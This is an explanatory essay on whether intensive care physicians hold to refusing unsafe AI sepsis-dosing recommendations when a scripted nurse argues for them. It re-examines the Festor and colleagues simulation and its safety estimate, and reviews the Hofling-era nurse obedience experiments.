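# Whether clinicians resist persuasion to follow unsafe AI recommendations

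## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some hospital software now suggests a diagnosis, a dose or the next step in a patient's treatment, though a clinician usually still makes the decision. Suppose that a physician in an intensive care unit is treating a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She has settled on a dose of the drug that keeps the patient's blood pressure up. Then a screen by the bed shows an AI system's recommended dose, which is several times higher. She thinks it would harm the patient and refuses it. A nurse who has read the same screen asks whether she is sure.

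Few studies have examined how often clinicians in her position resist or give in, and why. The closest experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), staged much the same scene with 38 physicians and a researcher playing the nurse. Most of the other evidence comes from related subjects, such as obedience to orders or trust in faulty machines, and is easy to misread without a few distinctions.

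An AI recommendation is a diagnosis, dose or action that a computer system proposes and a clinician may accept or refuse. It counts as unsafe when a panel of clinicians judges it likely to harm the patient, or when comparing it with a known correct answer shows that it probably would.

### Noticing, refusing and holding firm

The nurse's question can matter only after the physician has noticed that the advice is unsafe and decided to refuse it. Sticking to that refusal when someone objects is a separate step, and a clinician who has done everything right until then can still fail at it.

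Many studies of medical AI don't separate these steps because they record only the final answer. If a radiologist signs a report that repeats a machine's mistake, nobody can tell from the report whether she overlooked the mistake, saw it and deferred to the machine, or dropped her objection after talking to a colleague. Festor and colleagues separated the steps by asking each physician how far she agreed with the AI recommendation, and then whether she would stop it if it were about to reach the patient automatically. Stopping it is an override. The two answers can differ because a physician can dislike a dose and still think it tolerable. The nurse began to argue only after the physician had answered.

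A clinician who is unsure whether to accept or refuse a recommendation can also escalate, which means asking a senior colleague or a peer before deciding. Hospitals often have a formal route for this, which ECRI's *Chain of Command* (2021) describes as a structure in which clinicians take a concern up the lines of authority until someone resolves it.

Failures at the noticing and refusing steps are usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person acts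 on wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes, found both.

Commission errors are harder to interpret. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) uses the term only for cases where clinicians follow wrong AI advice while they possess clinical information that contradicts it. But a clinician can possess information without having taken it in. They may not have read the contrary blood result in the chart, or they may have read it and trusted the AI more. The patient gets the same wrong treatment either way, but failing to notice the result and failing to refuse the advice would need different remedies.

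According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people catch the fewest machine errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is nearly over. A clinician working alone with a screen can face all of these conditions. The physician in the opening example avoided automation bias, because she noticed the bad dose and refused it. Another person could still persuade her to reverse that decision, and a low rate of automation bias among clinicians doesn't guarantee that they would resist such persuasion.

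### Persuasion, conformity and orders

A colleague can undo a physician's refusal through persuasion, conformity or obedience. In persuasion, the colleague gives reasons that make the higher dose look acceptable, and the physician changes her mind. Conformity is changing one's stated judgement to match that of others without being ordered to. It requires no argument, and the person may still disagree in private. Obedience is following a command. Macmillan's *7.6 Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the pressure to conform, which can be subtle, with the pressure to obey, which is direct and explicit and comes from someone whose role gives them the right to command. Stanley Milgram studied obedience in the 1960s, in experiments where an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks.

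When the nurse asks "are you sure?", she is not giving an order. If she goes on to give reasons, she is attempting persuasion. Her question probably also creates some pressure to conform, since the physician now disagrees with both a colleague and the AI recommendation. An experiment that counts only changed decisions cannot distinguish persuasion from conformity. The difference affects what a hospital might do, because a physician who was convinced by a bad argument needs better information about the AI system, but one who gave in to avoid friction already knew enough.

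It also means that results from experiments like Milgram's do not apply directly, because high rates of obedience to an authority figure are little evidence of how people respond to a colleague with no power to command them.

### Who prescribes, who carries out, who supervises

Which of these pressures is available depends on rank. In an intensive care unit, a physician prescribes, a nurse carries out the prescription, and a senior physician (a consultant in Britain, an attending in the United States) supervises the junior ones. A nurse interviewed for *What Is Teamwork?*, a study of a team that resuscitates newborns, said that the decision was not hers and that her part was to help carry it out and perhaps offer an opinion.

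The authority gradient is the difference in rank between two members of a team, and it makes it harder for the junior one to object. NHS Leadership Academy's *3.1. Leadership as Position*, a training module for health service staff, calls a large difference steep and a small one shallow. A steep gradient suits a crisis, where one person has to decide fast, but that person then decides without drawing on what the rest of the team knows. People are more willing to challenge a decision when the gradient is shallow. When it is steep, they may stay silent or, according to *Facilitators and barriers influencing patient safety in Swedish hospitals*, adapt what they say to suit the person above them.

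A nurse who questions a physician's refusal to follow an AI recommendation is challenging someone with more authority. A consultant who tells a trainee to accept the AI system's dose has the power to supervise and assess her. If physicians resist pressure from the nurse, that is weak evidence about whether they would resist the consultant.

Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care physicians seldom prescribe an hourly dose. The physician typically sets a target for blood pressure or urine output and leaves the nurse to adjust the drug within a reasonable range. The nurse may therefore have more practice with doses despite her lower rank, and a sensible physician has grounds to listen when she objects.

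Hospitals also want nurses to speak up, which means voicing a safety concern to someone who could act on it. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer-ward staff, includes in its definition persisting until there is a clear resolution. A nurse who keeps pressing a physician to accept an unsafe dose therefore looks like a nurse doing what she was trained to do. The patient needs a physician who gives way to sound objections but not to unsound ones, rather than one who is stubborn with colleagues.

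### Why sepsis leaves room for argument

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The blood vessels widen and leak, the heart pumps less strongly, blood pressure falls, and the organs get too little blood. *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis* (2026) reports that 17% to 26% of patients with sepsis die in hospital, as do about 45% of those with septic shock, the most severe form.

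Besides treating the infection, physicians support the circulation with intravenous fluids, which refill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow the vessels and so raise blood pressure. The main vasopressor is noradrenaline (called norepinephrine in the US). Too little fluid or vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can narrow the vessels until some tissues lose their blood supply.

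The right amount of fluid between those dangers is disputed. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, suggests at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person, but rates the certainty of the evidence for that figure as low. For patients whose organs still lack blood afterwards, it accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid. The review *Sepsis* (2026) reports that two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in deaths between restrictive and comparator fluid strategies. The best time to start vasopressors is also unclear. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) concludes that starting them early is safe but does not improve survival when physicians do it for everyone.

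Researchers therefore have no set of correct doses to compare recommendations against. Festor and colleagues called a recommendation unsafe only when it involved extreme under- or overdosing, and an independent panel of intensive care specialists validated the cases. One example is a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high and whose heart valves are infected and leaking. A physician can recognize that this dose is bad without knowing the best one.

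Because the right dose is disputed, the objector can also argue that the AI's recommended dose may be better than the customary one. This is a fair argument when the recommendation is somewhat outside the usual range, and designers of such systems do hope to improve on current practice, but it is a poor argument for an extreme dose. A tired physician at a bedside may find it hard to tell whether a dose is somewhat unusual or extreme.

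### Measuring the pull of advice

Accepting or refusing is a yes-or-no matter, but a dose can also move part of the way. Researchers measure that movement with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person covers after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. In an invented example, a physician first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. The AI system recommends 0.75, and she settles on 0.23. She has moved 0.13 out of a possible 0.65, so the weight is 0.2.

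*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) gives 0.3 as the typical mean weight in experiments of this kind, so the physician has relied on the advice less than most people do. Yet she has more than doubled the dose. For scale, the intensive care unit in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* adds a second drug when noradrenaline above 0.1 fails to hold the blood pressure. If the system had recommended 0.15 and she had adopted it completely, her weight would have been 1, but the dose would have risen by only 0.05. The change in dose is the weight multiplied by the distance to the advice, so a small weight is enough to do harm when the advice is extreme.

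A similar pattern appears in Festor and colleagues' data. The weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. Fluid rates shifted less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour) than after safe advice (80), so the pattern does not always hold.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that doctors changed their estimates more when a risk calculator's figure was further from their own. In the study, 157 British general practitioners estimated the cancer risk of hypothetical patients before and after seeing the calculator's figure. They moved about two thirds of a point further for each extra point between that figure and their first estimate. The increase slowed as the gap grew but did not reverse,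 as it might have if doctors dismissed advice very far from their own view. The calculator was validated, though, so we can't assume that they would have followed absurd figures in the same way.

In the same experiment, the mean weight given to the calculator's figure was 0.54, but few doctors split the difference. They ignored the calculator in 29% of answers and adopted its figure outright in 27%, while only 12% of answers fell near the middle. With drug doses, such a mixture could be dangerous, and the average could hide the danger. If nine physicians ignore an extreme recommendation and the tenth adopts it, the mean weight is only 0.1, but one patient still receives the full extreme dose.

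The weight of advice measures how much the AI recommendation shifts the physician's own prescription. Whether she then lets the nurse talk her out of overriding the AI is a separate measurement.

### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette study, clinicians make decisions about written or on-screen cases. Researchers can run these studies online and collect many answers. In the study by Pálfi and colleagues, general practitioners gave 3,140. Every participant sees the same facts, and the researchers can vary one thing at a time. However, the case is complete from the start and doesn't change, and there is usually no colleague present to disagree with. Vignettes are good for measuring how much advice changes a judgement, but much less good for measuring social pressure.

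A high-fidelity simulation puts the clinician in a staged room with a mannequin, working monitors and people playing assigned roles. A confederate, a research team member who plays a colleague, can deliver a scripted challenge, which is a fixed set of remarks meant to change the clinician's decision. This lets researchers watch what clinicians do under pressure instead of asking what they would do, but it limits the sample size. Festor and colleagues recorded 228 cases, and the nurse argued in only 38 of them, so one physician changing her mind shifts the result by nearly three percentage points. Their simulation suite also lacked the competing demands and time pressure of a real unit.

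In both kinds of study, the AI system may be invented. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with invented AI suggestions measured their response to purported advice, and that the results might differ for a tool in actual use. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and in the sepsis simulation two of every six recommendations were unsafe. Clinicians have reason to stay alert when errors are that frequent, but would have much less reason with a hospital system that fails once in several hundred cases. Simulations may therefore well overstate how reliably clinicians notice a bad recommendation in ordinary work.

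Workplace reports, such as surveys, interviews and complaints, come from settings with real patients and managers. They can show that a kind of pressure exists and what form it takes, including forms that no researcher thought to script. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people with a grievance are more likely to report and nobody counts the occasions when nothing happened. Often, nobody has independently checked that the disputed recommendation was unsafe either. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites a survey in which 58% of nurses had been in situations where they felt it was unsafe to speak up. It also cites a simulation in which nurses and trainee doctors challenged a senior anaesthetist's dangerous actions only a few times, even when the drug he was giving would have been fatal. The survey shows how common the feeling is among nurses, but only the simulation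 could show how people acted when faced with the danger.

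## The simulation in which a nurse argued for the AI

Festor and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The 38 physicians ranged from junior trainees to consultants, and each had worked in adult intensive care for at least two months. Eight had some experience of AI research. The paper came out in February 2025. The team's October 2023 preprint, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), includes the nurse's exact lines and the details of all six patients, and a few of its numbers differ from the published ones.

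### Six patients, each with a safe and an unsafe recommendation

The researchers told each physician that they would review several patients with sepsis and prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the coming hour, once before seeing an AI tool's advice and once after. They described the tool as successfully validated on past records in several settings, but not yet evaluated prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. The tool did not exist; the researchers had written every recommendation themselves, and they told the physicians this at the end of the session.

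According to the trial's registration, copied at ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the endorsement was lukewarm because a system without prospective evidence could plausibly make unsafe suggestions. Physicians therefore had some reason to trust the tool and an obvious reason to check it. A hospital that had bought a system and trained its staff to use it would be endorsing it much more strongly.

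In each case, the physician first examined the patient, a mannequin with a pulse and breath sounds. The room had a working monitor, a paper chart with blood results, and a handover note. The physician chose an hourly rate for each drug, rated her confidence from 1 to 10, and said whether she wanted to escalate. Then she saw the AI recommendation, along with four kinds of explanation for it. She rated how far she agreed and answered the questions about dose, confidence and escalation again. Finally, she said whether she would override the recommendation.

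Every physician saw all six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice. The order varied, but the first case always came with safe advice so that physicians would start with some trust in the system. The preprint gives both versions of the advice for each patient. In the table, fluid is in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mean blood pressure is estimated from the mannequin's systolic and diastolic readings as (systolic + 2 × diastolic) / 3.

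| Patient | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man, 50, pneumonia, recently admitted | 54 | fluid 900, noradrenaline 0 | fluid 40, noradrenaline 0 |
| 2. Woman, 84, urinary infection | 61 | fluid 70, noradrenaline 0.09 | fluid 5, noradrenaline 0.75 |
| 3. Woman, 42, new infection after eight days on a ventilator | 69 | fluid 50, noradrenaline 0.04 | fluid 100, noradrenaline 0.54 |
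| 4. Man, 63, surgery for a perforated colon | 80 | fluid 236, noradrenaline 0.38 | fluid 20, noradrenaline 0 |
| 5. Woman, 33, infected and leaking heart valves | 60 | fluid 30, noradrenaline 0.02 | fluid 278, noradrenaline 0.47 |
| 6. Man, 29, infection destroying tissue under the skin | 65 | fluid 0, noradrenaline 0.19 | fluid 377, noradrenaline 0.02 |

Three of the unsafe recommendations are large overdoses of noradrenaline (patients 2, 3 and 5). Two stop or nearly stop the drug in patients who depend on it (patients 4 and 6), and one nearly stops fluid for a man who still needs it. Patient 5 is the heart-valve case mentioned earlier. The published paper describes her blood pressure as elevated, but the mannequin's reading was 103/38, which is not high. The danger came from her leaking valves. Noradrenaline makes the heart pump against more resistance, which can push more fluid into the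 lungs when the valves leak.

Patient 2 is a good example of these errors. She is 84, normally has high blood pressure, and came in the night before with what is probably a urinary infection that has spread to her blood. She is drowsy and confused. Since admission she has taken in 3.5 litres more fluid than she has lost, yet her blood pressure is still only 84/50 and she is passing very little urine. She also has a chronic lung disease, so giving her a lot more fluid is risky. A small dose of noradrenaline makes sense. The safe advice is 0.09 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the unsafe advice is 0.75, more than eight times as much. Assuming she weighs 60 kilograms, the safe dose delivers about 0.3 milligrams over the hour and the unsafe one 2.7 milligrams.

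The unsafe recommendation is for the right drug at a badly wrong dose. A nurse could defend it by pointing out that the blood pressure on the monitor is still too low, but the scripted nurse never made an argument like this.

### The nurse's script

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse had three attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse argued for the unsafe dose if the physician had refused it and against it if the physician had allowed it, using the same three themes either way. The lines below paraphrase the preprint's script.

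| Theme | To a physician who would stop the unsafe dose | To a physician who would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | The AI has seen thousands more patients than we have. Are you really sure? | How do we know it has seen a patient like ours? Are you really sure? |
| New technology | Why have new technology if we don't make the most of it for our patients? | Do we really understand how this AI was made? |
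| Legal exposure | What if it goes wrong and the family see that we went against the AI? | What if it goes wrong and the family see that we followed a computer over our own judgement? |

The argument from numbers is the best of the three. A system trained on thousands of records has, in a sense, drawn on more cases than any physician, which is some reason to take an unexpected recommendation seriously. But it does little to justify a dose eight times too high for this patient, and the mirror version includes roughly that reply. The technology argument gives no reason to think the dose is right. The legal argument concerns blame, so a physician could be persuaded by it and still believe the dose would hurt the patient.

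None of the lines mentions the patient's blood pressure, her urine output or the dose itself, which are what real disagreements at a bedside are usually about. The nurse also had to keep to the script, so a physician who explained her refusal would have heard the next prepared remark instead of an answer. Every physician faced the same challenge, because the lines were scripted and the same researcher played the nurse throughout. But this also means that the result depends on three generic arguments and on how persuasive that researcher was.

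### How often physicians stopped the AI

Before the nurse argued for the AI, physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They could clearly tell the two kinds apart, but they would still have let about 13 dangerous doses through and blocked many acceptable ones.

In the abstract, Festor and colleagues give a more flattering contrast, saying that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. But the 92% includes cases in which the physician would not have stopped the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion, while the 29% counts only stops. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so the matching figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%, depending on how often physicians did both. Counting only stops, the fair comparison is 83% against 29%. These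 percentages are also shares of recommendations, not of clinicians, since each physician saw two unsafe ones.

Whether a request for help should count as a rejection is debatable. The published percentages imply that physicians asked for help after about 43 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and that in about 36 of those cases they would also have stopped the dose. In the other seven or so, they would have let the dose run. The authors count these as caught because a senior colleague would most likely reject the dose. In about six further cases, physicians neither asked for help nor stopped the dose.

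That is probably true of the colleague, but the question was about a dose that would be given automatically. A physician who lets it run while she waits for a call back has not yet protected the patient. Not all of these requests came from alarm at the AI, since physicians asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after unsafe advice.

Most of the escalation came from junior physicians, those with under five years in intensive care. They asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians (65% and 25% in the preprint). Juniors stopped slightly fewer of the unsafe recommendations, 79% against 83%, but when requests for help are included, they did slightly better, 94% against 91%. Neither gap is close to statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of 0.11 for the first gap, but the two-sided z-test it describes gives about 0.66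 on those percentages, which is even weaker evidence of a difference. The clear result is that juniors ask for help far more often, which protects patients only where somebody senior is free to answer.

The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians wanted to stop would matter more in a unit where unsafe recommendations were rare. In the simulation a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 63 of the 107 stops were justified. If physicians behaved the same way in a unit where only 2% were unsafe, about one stop in 18 would block a dangerous dose, and the rest would block acceptable ones. A nurse in that unit who asked "are you sure you'd override it?" would usually be right to ask, and a physician who had learned to dismiss such questions would be making a mistake. The experiment didn't test how physicians respond when the nurse's challenge is justified, because the nurse argued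 only over unsafe recommendations and never over the 44 safe ones that physicians wanted to stop.

### Two physicians who changed their minds

In 36 of the 38 challenged cases, the physician kept to her decision. The other two physicians, both junior, had said they would stop the unsafe dose but then agreed to let it through.

A serious gap in both versions of the paper is that they don't report which argument, if any, moved the two who gave way, or what reasons the other 36 gave for holding out. If the argument from numbers persuaded the two, they had come to believe something false about the dose. If the legal argument did, they may have known that the dose was bad and worried about blame. If none of the arguments mattered much, they may simply have got tired of disagreeing. The authors suggest that a short briefing on the nurse's three themes might have prevented the change, but that covers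 all these possibilities and doesn't indicate which one is right.

The precision of the headline figure needs correcting too. Festor and colleagues put resistance at 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 103%. Since no more than 100% of physicians can resist, something has gone wrong. The method is the Wald interval, which takes the observed proportion p in a sample of n and goes the same distance either way:

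p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This works well for large samples and middling proportions, but badly when nearly everyone does the same thing, because the uncertainty is then lopsided. Here the true rate could be a good deal lower than 95% but only a little higher. An exact binomial interval puts the share of physicians swayed by this nurse between about 0.6% and 18%, or from roughly one in 150 to almost one in five.

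The 38 challenged physicians are still the wrong denominator, because only a physician who has refused a dose can be talked into accepting it. The paper doesn't say how many of the 38 had refused. Physicians failed to stop about 13 unsafe recommendations in total, so the number is between 25, if all 13 were among the challenged cases, and 38, if none were. If the failures were spread evenly, it is about 32. Two out of 32 is 6%, with an exact interval of roughly 0.8% to 21%. Two out of 25 is 8%, and the interval reaches 26%. Changing the denominator hardly affects the best estimate, but it raises the upper end of the interval from nearly one in five to possibly one in four.

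### The nurse as a safeguard

With the physicians who had accepted the unsafe dose, probably about six of the 38, the nurse followed the opposite script and argued against the AI. The nurse asked whether the AI had ever seen a patient like theirs and whether anyone really understood it. These were reasonable questions to ask about a dangerous dose, but none of the physicians changed their minds.

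In the preprint, Festor and colleagues write that interactions between people can also play a role in the "appropriate rejection of unsafe recommendations". This didn't happen in any case in their data. Zero out of six is compatible with a true success rate of up to 46%, so a nurse may still be able to stop a physician from following a bad recommendation, but the experiment gives no evidence that a sceptical colleague will catch what the physician misses.

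Physicians could have produced the 95% result either by weighing the nurse's arguments and rejecting the bad ones or by paying no attention to the nurse. Only the first group would be safe to work with, and the two groups would behave differently only when the nurse was right. In this experiment, the few physicians who heard a sound objection ignored it just as firmly as most of the others ignored an unsound one.

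The experiment could also overstate the effect of the nurse's arguments, because it had no control condition in which the nurse asked a neutral question, such as "shall I go ahead, then?", three times. People sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again, particularly if they were unsure at first. The two juniors might have changed theirs without hearing any argument. The unsafe cases without a challenge can't provide the missing baseline, because nobody in them asked the physician a second time whether she would stop the dose.

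The nurse's challenge was probably added to a study of something else. The description copied at ClinicalTrials.Veeva covers dose changes and the detection of unsafe advice, but does not mention the nurse's arguments. The preprint's stated primary objective is detecting and rejecting unsafe recommendations, or asking for help, and its secondary objectives do not include persuasion either. In the published paper, persuasion has become the second of two primary objectives. Reporting an interesting result is not improper, but this history helps explain why the design of this part of the study is so limited, with one challenge per physician and no control.

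### Why a colleague on a ward might succeed more often

Several features of the experiment made refusal easier than it would be at work. The size of the errors is probably the most important. A physician who has just prescribed 0.1 for patient 2 doesn't need much courage to reject 0.75. A recommendation of 0.25 would be much harder to reject, because a colleague could reasonably argue for it.

The paper acknowledges that its conservative definition of "unsafe" could make physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are. It defends the definition on the grounds that nobody can say exactly which dose causes harm in sepsis and that large numbers of clinicians are hard to recruit. It doesn't extend this caveat to persuasion, but it should, because the more obvious an error is, the harder it is for the nurse to persuade a physician to accept it.

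They also address the opposite objection, that "unsafe" is only a matter of opinion when there is no correct dose, and that an extreme dose might suit some patients. They point to their panel and say they designed the unsafe advice to look inappropriate to most clinicians. For future studies, they recommend using expert panels, legal documents that show which decisions could make a clinician liable, or both. This is a good answer for the six cases in the study. Nobody is likely to argue for suddenly stopping noradrenaline in patient 4, who was already at 0.34 and rising.

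It is less helpful for systems meant to improve on current practice, which will sometimes recommend things that most clinicians would not do. A physician given strange advice by a system that is right on average has to work out whether the advice is a discovery or a mistake, which the paper calls the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A panel of clinicians would tend to mark both discoveries and mistakes as unsafe. The experiment did not include this situation, which is where a nurse's argument from numbers has some force.

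The other differences are in the setting. The nurse had no power over the physician. There was also no time pressure, since the team had allowed about seven minutes for each case and physicians could take longer. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 19 physicians whose eye movements were recorded took 5.4 minutes on average. Just before the nurse's argument, each physician had also prescribed her own dose twice, rated her agreement with the AI, and said aloud that she would stop it. Physicians on a ward don't go through these steps before an argument, and people don't like to reverse a position they have just stated in front of others.

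Festor and colleagues argue that AI systems for sepsis generally recommend hourly doses, so the task, though unusual now, resembles the work physicians will face once such systems arrive. They accept that physicians could not change anything besides the doses, such as sedation or antibiotics, and made one decision per patient instead of following the patient over time. They say that adding more decision points would have created so many possible scenarios that too few physicians would have faced the same one to compare their decisions. They also argue that the simulation, despite its limits, is much closer to practice than written cases are.

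These replies are a fair defence of the first part of the experiment, in which the physician was alone with the AI, but a weaker defence of the second. The disagreement with the nurse was the least realistic part of the simulation, and a better mannequin or a second decision an hour later would not have fixed that. A more convincing test could have kept everything else the same and let an experienced nurse argue freely from the patient's chart.

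The authors claim only that this kind of persuasion exists, and say that their sample is too small to estimate how likely it is. That is about right, though if anything the missing control makes even this modest claim a little less secure. The experiment does establish, as one would hope, that most physicians who have just rejected a gross dosing error will not reverse themselves because a nurse makes three general remarks in favour of AI.

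### The estimate that 99.8% of patients would be safe

The simulation belonged to a larger effort. The university that helped to fund it describes, in University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, a project on how to assure the safety of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The Imperial team had built such a system, the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of past intensive care patients to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. A technical report from the project combines the simulation with an earlier analysis of that system, and arrives at the estimate that 99.8% of patients would receive safe treatment. It multiplies three numbers:

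0.16 × 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0015

The 0.16 is the share of situations in which one of four defined hazards could arise, the 0.12 is the share of those in which the AI recommends the hazardous action, and the 0.08 is the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians neither stopped nor escalated. Their product, about 0.15%, is the chance that the AI makes a hazardous recommendation and physicians neither stop nor escalate it. The chance that this does not happen is a little over 99.8%.

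The first two numbers come from Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They went through 984,269 data points from the records of intensive care patients in an American database and looked for four dangerous combinations:

- no vasopressor and almost no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure
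- no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and probably too little blood volume
- the maximum rate of fluid for a patient who has already had far too much

The patient was in a condition where one of these was possible at about 158,000 data points, or 16%. After the team had retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for hazardous choices, it still recommended the hazardous action at 18,929 of them, or 12%. (The paper also reports that the retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians had. That is a different quantity which happens to round to the same number.)

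The simulation's data were probably complete by November 2022, more than two years before the paper came out, although none of the available records proves it. The technical report's file name suggests that date, and the 8% in the report matches the final published miss rate, which would be a coincidence if many physicians had still to take part. The dates that can be checked are compatible with this. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, gives July 2022 as the start. The study's bibliography records that on 4 January 2023 the team looked up the national proportion of women in intensive care medicine, which they used to describe their finished sample. In 2023 they also presented results in a workshop abstract, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions*.

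The first problem with the estimate is that it gives the risk per decision rather than per patient. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier study by the same group, the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients and made a new recommendation for each four-hour block of a patient's stay. If the 984,269 data points came from about that many patients, each patient contributed about 58 of them. If each of those 58 decisions independently carried a 0.15% risk, a patient would have a chance of between 8% and 9% of receiving at least one hazardous recommendation that nobody catches. The real share would be lower, though certainly not as low as 0.15%, because the same very sick patients probably account for many of the hazards.

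The three numbers also don't describe the same errors. The 8% comes from the six unsafe recommendations in the simulation, none of which meets any of the four definitions that produced the 16% and the 12%. Patient 2's dose of 0.75 is above the threshold for a maximum vasopressor dose, but that hazard requires a mean pressure above 95, and hers was about 61. Patient 1 comes closest to meeting a definition. His mean pressure was low enough for the first hazard, and he was to receive no vasopressor, but his 40 millilitres of fluid an hour is over the limit of 20. Under the earlier analysis's rules, all six recommendations would have counted as safe. Festor and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that many more hazards remained to be added, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure.

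The 99.8% would change little whether physicians caught every unsafe recommendation or none. Multiplying only the first two numbers gives 1.9%, so if physicians approved every recommendation, the same method would still count 98.1% of decisions as safe. If only a stop counted as a rescue, and not a request for help, the miss rate would be 17% and the result 99.7%. If a nurse then persuaded another 5% of physicians, the result would still be 99.6%. The measure is therefore of little use for judging how well physicians protect patients from the AI, or how much damage a persuasive colleague could do.

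The calculation also assumes that physicians would catch the AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations as often as they caught the ones the researchers invented. The researchers designed theirs to look strange to almost any clinician. The AI Clinician learned from what clinicians had done, and the hazards in the database are often things that clinicians do themselves. At 54% of the data points with low blood pressure, the treating clinicians had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues point out that some had good reasons, such as having stopped active treatment because the patient was dying. But where the reason was haste or oversight, an AI system that also recommended doing nothing would have reinforced the mistake, and the physician would have had no reason to reject the recommendation, whether or not a nurse argued for it.

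## Experiments on orders and peer pressure without AI

The nurse in the sepsis simulation had no power over the physician, and nobody else in the room supported the nurse. On a real ward, the person defending an AI recommendation might be the physician's supervisor, or one of several colleagues who all agree. Researchers have studied both kinds of pressure for decades, using drugs, procedures and diagnoses that no computer had proposed.

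### A telephone order for twice the maximum dose

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 hospital nurses who didn't know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a review of the study and its successors, describes the procedure. A man telephoned each nurse during a night shift and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of the nurses had met him. He asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten and give 20 milligrams to a patient called Mr Jones. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorization when he arrived in about ten minutes.

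The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. But the nurses had good reasons to refuse. The hospital did not allow them to give medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the label showed that the dose was too high. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses fetched the drug and set off towards the patient before a hidden observer stopped them.

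Hofling's team also described the call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. Their answers differ sharply from what the nurses who received the call did, but the comparison isn't fair, because most of the 33 were students and they were answering a questionnaire with no impatient doctor on the line. Still, the result fits with *Conformity, obedience, and the Better than Average Effect in health professional students*, in which Violato, King and Bulut found that students expect to resist this kind of pressure better than their peers would. Clinicians' predictions that they would stand up to a senior are therefore poor evidence that they would.

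The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was above the maximum. The rest had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So only ten or so of the 21 nurses counted in the 95% compliance rate knowingly deferred to the doctor. None of the 21 had refused at first. Dr Smith made one request and never had to argue for it, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily someone with authority can reverse a refusal.

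The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. The nurses were breaking a rule that everyone around them broke. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still as worrying, because hospitals have many rules that staff commonly break.

Hofling's team could hardly have run the experiment without deception, since a nurse who knew about the test would have read the label carefully. But the nurses had not consented and could not withdraw, and the experience distressed some of them. Even with a debriefing, it must have been unpleasant to learn that they had been ready to give a patient a double dose. According to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would allow such a study only under strict conditions. The site reports finding no recent repetition of it on real wards.

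### When the nurses knew the drug

Rank and Jacobson published the only close follow-up in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses and again ordered an overdose, but the caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew of, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to their colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

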